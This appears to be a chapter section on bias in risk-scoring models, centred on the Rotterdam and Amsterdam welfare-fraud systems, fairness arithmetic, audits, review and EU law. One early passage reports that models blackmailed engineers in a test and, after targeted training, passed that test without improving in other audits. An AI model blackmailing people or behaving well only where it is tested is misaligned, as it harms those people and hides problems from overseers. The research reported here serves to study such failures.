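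Asking models to be fair also had mixed results in the Toma City hiring game and with the coding agents that graded answers. An instruction covers only the features its writer thought of, so a model told to ignore race and sex may still prefer loan applications written in a formal tone.

### Repairs that work only in the tested format

Fixes for bias can fail when the prompt changes, as when an instruction works on a short description but not on a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks mention an earlier attempt to edit racial bias out of two small language models, which roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt was reworded. Their own edit was more robust. They derived it from invented cases, and it still worked on real CVs, with different companies and with a stricter standard for acceptance.

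Developers of large models have had the same difficulty with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* describes a test in which models had blackmailed engineers. After developers trained models on similar scenarios, the models stopped misbehaving in the test but did no better in separate audits. This is worse for an owner than an ordinary failure, because the test no longer reveals the problem.

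In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers gave a model extra training on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The documents about bad behaviour affected the model's answers to questions that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The choice of documents made little difference in more realistic conversations and tasks.

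These studies concern the model's own misbehaviour rather than its judgements of people, and some repairs of this kind have generalised. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents could measure their progress because all ten problems already had public tests. The workshop's owner would first have to build a test for hoods, then build a second test in a different format, such as video from the counter instead of photographs, and use the second only after finishing the repair.

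## Correcting trust decisions in use

A repaired model can still score people wrongly in use, and what happens to them then depends on the organisation that acts on the scores. Welfare-fraud scoring is well documented because two Dutch cities let journalists examine their models. Each model estimated whose claims were likely to be wrong, and staff investigated the people it flagged.

### Rotterdam's risk scores

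Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021 it ranked them with a model that the consultancy Accenture helped build, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some investigations involved only documents, but in others officials visited people's homes and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and its code from the city, which also accidentally released the training data.

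The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood and knowledge of Dutch. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED story carried by the Pulitzer Center, counts 54 subjective assessments by caseworkers among them, some about appearance. In the story's example, a caseworker has noted that a fictional single mother's "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle are unsuitable for job application".

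The model received a 1 if a caseworker had written a general comment and a 0 if the field was empty, so a note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" affected their score in the same way as a note that they did show it. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model used their notes. Lighthouse Reports found that people with weak Dutch had fewer comments in fields such as "attitude", and that this slightly raised the score of a fictional migrant worker.

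The training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of people the city picked at random. The records did not separate honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. They also mixed people chosen at random with people chosen because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups. If officials picked men at random and women on good tips, the records would show more violations among women even if both sexes broke the rules equally often.

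The data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was nevertheless the model's most important input, and being young raised the score.

Lighthouse Reports used a counterfactual test to find out which features affected the model's scores. They made two copies of the training data, set one feature to a different value in each, and compared how many people scored above the cutoff for the riskiest tenth. People were 2.2 times as likely to score above the cutoff with weak Dutch as with strong Dutch, and women were 1.25 times as likely to do so as men. Parents made up 1.7 times their expected share of the high scorers in the original data, but having one child raised that share by only 9% when nothing else changed, so most of the parents' disadvantage came from other features associated with parenthood. Copies that turned everyone into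 a migrant mother produced more than five times as many high scorers as copies that turned everyone into a single Dutch man.

In WIRED's worked example, a typical 30-year-old man ranked 16,815th out of 30,000. A higher number meant more suspicion, and everyone above 27,000 risked an investigation. Speaking Arabic instead of Dutch moved him up 3,396 places, and sharing a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood moved him up another 5,245, to 25,456. A caseworker's doubt that he would find a job in Rotterdam added 3,290, which put him above 27,000.

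The model gained little from all this information. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If accuracy here means the share of investigations that uncovered a violation, that share would have been about 32% with the model and 21% with random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

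The city withheld the investigations' outcomes, so the journalists could not tell whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often or the model wrongly flagged them more often. Their tests are good evidence that the model relied on language, sex and age, but they do not show how many innocent people it flagged for those reasons. Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias. It had already changed the model's inputs four times, and it suspended the model in 2021 after an external review and after its own tests found biases it could not remove.

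### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits came to light. Over six years, authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city tried to avoid a similar scandal.

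Smart Check screened new applications for benefits and sent suspicious ones to investigators. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose a type of model whose predictions are easy to trace to individual features and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It consulted privacy officials, the consultancy Deloitte and its own Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients. The council persuaded the city to drop several features, including age, but still wanted the project stopped because it considered the intrusion disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

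Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on past applications and had staff reassess those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although the model did not use nationality, it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations seldom do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

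The city then reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to past applicants of Western nationality who had needed investigating and to those of non-Western nationality who had not, and less weight to the rest. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, it sent more people to investigators than the old procedure had, instead of fewer, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigating. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

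Weighting cases by group and outcome can replace one prejudice with its opposite, as it could with the workshop's hooded borrowers. But it can't fully explain the results in Amsterdam, where the gap between men and women also reversed although nobody had reweighted the data by sex. The applicants may have changed, or the gap may have been partly due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a gap of 22% would arise by chance about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, such a gap would arise by chance only about one time in 30.

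The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts disagree about performance but less about bias, because an inconclusive result could mean that the pilot was too small to confirm a real gap.

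Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias against women and Dutch nationals had not been corrected.

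### Why removing one disparity can open another

Even the first version of Smart Check was not simply biased against people without Dutch nationality. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures from its results.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |
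| Flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows one for Dutch applicants, whose flags were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When reweighting narrowed the gap in wrongful flags, the gap in the last measure grew.

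The reason is arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that really is unreliable, and m the share of those people whom the model misses. Let v be its precision, the share of its flags that are right. The false-alarm rate a, the share of reliable people whom it wrongly flags, is then

a = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − v) / v] · (1 − m)

In the tool-lending workshop, 9 of the 20 hooded borrowers and 15 of the 80 others return their tools late. If the robot has a precision of 80% and misses 20% of late borrowers in both groups, it correctly flags 7.2 hooded borrowers on average. These are 80% of its flags in that group, so it also wrongly flags 1.8 of the 11 punctual hooded borrowers, or 16.4%. Among the others, it correctly flags 12 late borrowers and wrongly flags 3 of the 65 punctual ones, or 4.6%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a punctual borrower with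 a hood is more than three times as likely to be refused as one without.

The owner can equalise the false alarms, but only by giving up equality elsewhere.

| What the owner equalises | False-alarm rate, hood / no hood | Precision, hood / no hood | Late borrowers missed, hood / no hood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and missed cases | 16.4% / 4.6% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% |
| False alarms and missed cases | 10% / 10% | 87% / 65% | 20% / 20% |
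| False alarms and precision | 4.6% / 4.6% | 80% / 80% | 77% / 20% |

If base rates differ, no model can make all three measures equal unless it raises no false alarms or catches nobody. The choice in the table is therefore about whom the mistakes harm. Refusing a punctual borrower harms that person, while lending to a late one harms the owner and whoever needs the tool next.

Despite this result, a better model can shrink a disparity, though not eliminate it, without creating a new one. If the robot improved to 90% precision and missed only 10% of late borrowers in each group, the false-alarm rates would fall to 8.2% and 2.3%. The gap between them would halve, and the other two measures would remain equal across the groups. Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another is therefore too strong.

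The arithmetic also doesn't excuse a rule that uses an irrelevant feature. The robot that refuses everyone in a hood wrongly refuses all 11 punctual people with hoods and none of the 65 without, which is far worse than the formula requires. Base rates can also change. If the workshop installed a drop box and night workers became as punctual as day workers, both groups would have the same rate of late returns and the conflict would disappear. Clearer forms might do something similar for welfare, because Rotterdam itself attributes many violations to recipients' duty to report small changes, which many of them don't understand.

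Recorded base rates can also mislead. A group may have a high recorded rate of violations because its members break the rules more often, or because past investigations focused on that group.

Balancing a model between two groups doesn't ensure balance for groups that cut across them. From the start, Smart Check wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting by nationality widened that gap. The city had not looked at parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model balanced by nationality could still discriminate against migrant women, or against those in certain postcodes. An authority can test more combinations, but each combination contains fewer people, which makes the error rates for that group less certain.

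### Checking some people at random

An authority that investigates only the people its model flags learns little about the rest, so it also needs to check some people regardless of their scores. Rotterdam investigated some randomly chosen recipients throughout its use of the model. Without the 21% figure from those checks, nobody could have known how much the training data overstated violations.

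If the model's picks reveal a violation 32% of the time and random picks 21%, then making 100 of 1,000 yearly checks random would find about 11 fewer violations, but it would give the city an unbiased estimate of the violation rate in the whole population. Estimates for small groups would take longer. Only about seven of the 100 people checked at random each year would be under 27. The city would need about 64 to estimate their rate to within ten percentage points, which would take about nine years. To get that estimate sooner, it could sample more young people and correct for that when calculating the overall rate.

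The city would also have to record how it chose each person. Rotterdam trained its model on a mix of random checks, targeted campaigns and the model's own selections. Without a record of which cases were random, a city can't use them to correct the others.

About four in five people checked at random in Rotterdam had done nothing wrong. A random check should therefore be as light as possible, for example a request for one document. Random selection spreads the burden evenly, but it doesn't make a home visit less intrusive.

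### Withholding a judgement

When a model has information only about someone's appearance, it can delay the decision until it has better evidence. The robot in the first workshop could ask every borrower which shift they work. If they answered honestly, refusing night workers instead of people in hoods would cut late returns from 15 to 8 without reducing the number of loans.

The robot has to ask everybody. If it asked only people in hoods, they would face extra questions because of their clothes, and the night workers without hoods would still get their tools.

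When a model has relevant information as well as appearance, a practical rule is to withhold judgement whenever changing someone's appearance would change the decision. Suppose the robot's shift records are wrong for 20% of people and its cutoff is 20%. It refuses a recorded day worker with a hood (24%) and lends to one without (12.4%), so a clerk would have to look up the real shifts of all 68 recorded day workers. The robot refuses recorded night workers with or without a hood. If only 5% of the records were wrong, the hood would never change a decision at this cutoff. How often a model must withhold judgement therefore also shows how poor its relevant information is.

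Somebody still has to decide what happens in the meantime. A month's wait for a benefit may harm an applicant without savings almost as much as a refusal.

### Whether human reviewers correct the model

Amsterdam left decisions on applications flagged by Smart Check to its staff. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for the system, describes three steps: one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city wrote instructions and trained its staff to avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged, because reviewing only flagged cases can correct mistaken flags but cannot find people the model missed.

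A flag counted as wrong only if staff disagreed with it, so the wrong flags recorded in the pilot are some evidence that reviewers did not simply follow the model. But the pilot can't show how many wrong flags they confirmed. Excessive trust in the model could even have made it look fairer. The pilot found that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. If reviewers accepted flags of women more readily than flags of men, fewer flags of women would count as mistakes, and the measured gap would be smaller than the real one.

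An authority could test this by hiding the score from reviewers in a random half of cases. If reviewers find fault with far more flagged applications when they can see the flag than when it is hidden, they are following the score. To learn whether they are right to follow it, the authority would also need reliable later evidence, such as documents that settle whether the applicant was entitled to the money.

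Reviewers can widen a gap between groups as well as narrow it. With 80% precision and 20% missed, the robot wrongly refuses 16.4% of punctual borrowers with hoods and 4.6% of the rest. A fair clerk who reverses half of the wrong refusals in each group halves both rates. A clerk who dislikes hoods might reverse a quarter of the wrong refusals for people with hoods and three quarters for the others, which lowers the rates to 12.3% and 1.2%. Both groups are wrongly refused less often than before, but hooded borrowers are now about ten times as likely as the others to be wrongly refused, up from three and a half times. Amsterdam's test of its own caseworkers suggests that this danger is real, though their bias ran against different groups from the model's.

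### Notice, appeal and monitoring

People can contest a score only if they know that it exists and what went into it. In Rotterdam, even the city could not always have explained a score. Half of the people in the training data had a 0 in the language field, and officials did not know what the 0 meant, so no applicant could have shown that such an entry was wrong.

Appeals work best when people can prove the fact in dispute. A benefit recipient can produce bank statements, but someone whom a robot refuses to lend a drill can't prove that she would have returned it. Appeals also reveal only some errors, because people whom the model wrongly trusts have no reason to complain, and those it wrongly distrusts may lack the time or confidence. No applicant can tell from her own case that a model flags women more often than men, because that requires data on all applicants.

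A right of appeal may do little to make such systems acceptable. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. The prospect of an appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of the AI. The study measured attitudes, so it doesn't show how many mistakes appeals would correct.

Monitoring can reveal disparities that individual complaints don't. Rotterdam's code included a script to test whether certain groups were overrepresented among high scorers. The city never used it, although officials say they ran similar tests. Amsterdam monitored its system better and caught a reversal that tests on earlier applications had missed. The city abandoned the system in 2023, but its register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists better selection and more equal treatment among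 the system's advantages.

Before the pilot, an authority should also decide what result would end it and how many cases it needs to detect that result. Amsterdam did set a condition that the model must not discriminate, but 1,600 applications were too few to show whether the model met it.

### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems according to their use. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, lists social scoring and the prediction of individual criminal offences among the banned practices. Both bans took effect in February 2025. The ban on predicting crime applies when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits, so it doesn't cover tools that help police assess evidence linked to an actual offence. Police who used a classifier like Wu and Zhang's, which they claimed could detect criminals from their faces, would probably break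 this ban.

The ban on social scoring covers only scores that are based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics and lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A system that checks benefit claims against income records is unlikely to fall under the ban. Rotterdam's system is a harder case because its inputs included whether people played sports and how long their last relationship had lasted.

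The Act allows credit scoring but classes it as high-risk, along with some systems that control access to public services. Developers of high-risk systems will have to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and prevent or correct them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of systems. In December 2026, a European bank that scores borrowers is therefore subject to the Act's bans and to older laws on data protection and discrimination, but not to the Act's main rules for credit scoring.

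Not all critics of the postponement want stricter rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments postpone this problem without fixing it.

Organisations often cannot audit their systems because they lack data on the groups they might be treating unfairly, and one amendment could help with this. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation extends this permission to organisations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. Under it, a city like Amsterdam would have a clearer legal basis for measuring error rates by ethnic group, though not for giving individual records to journalists.

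Discrimination law can cover features that look neutral. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin. Rotterdam later agreed that its language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. But many irrelevant features aren't linked to a protected group. A model that rated everyone with messy hair as untrustworthy might be just as unfair to each of them, and they would have less legal protection.

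The United States has no comparable national law for AI. The Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and protection now depends more on older laws, states and cities. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get a bias audit before using AI to screen staff. Europe's broader duties for recruitment tools are still a year away. New York's rule covers only employment, however, and welfare systems outside such rules can do great damage. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, in one of at least 11 cases where American states have used algorithms to help distribute public benefits.
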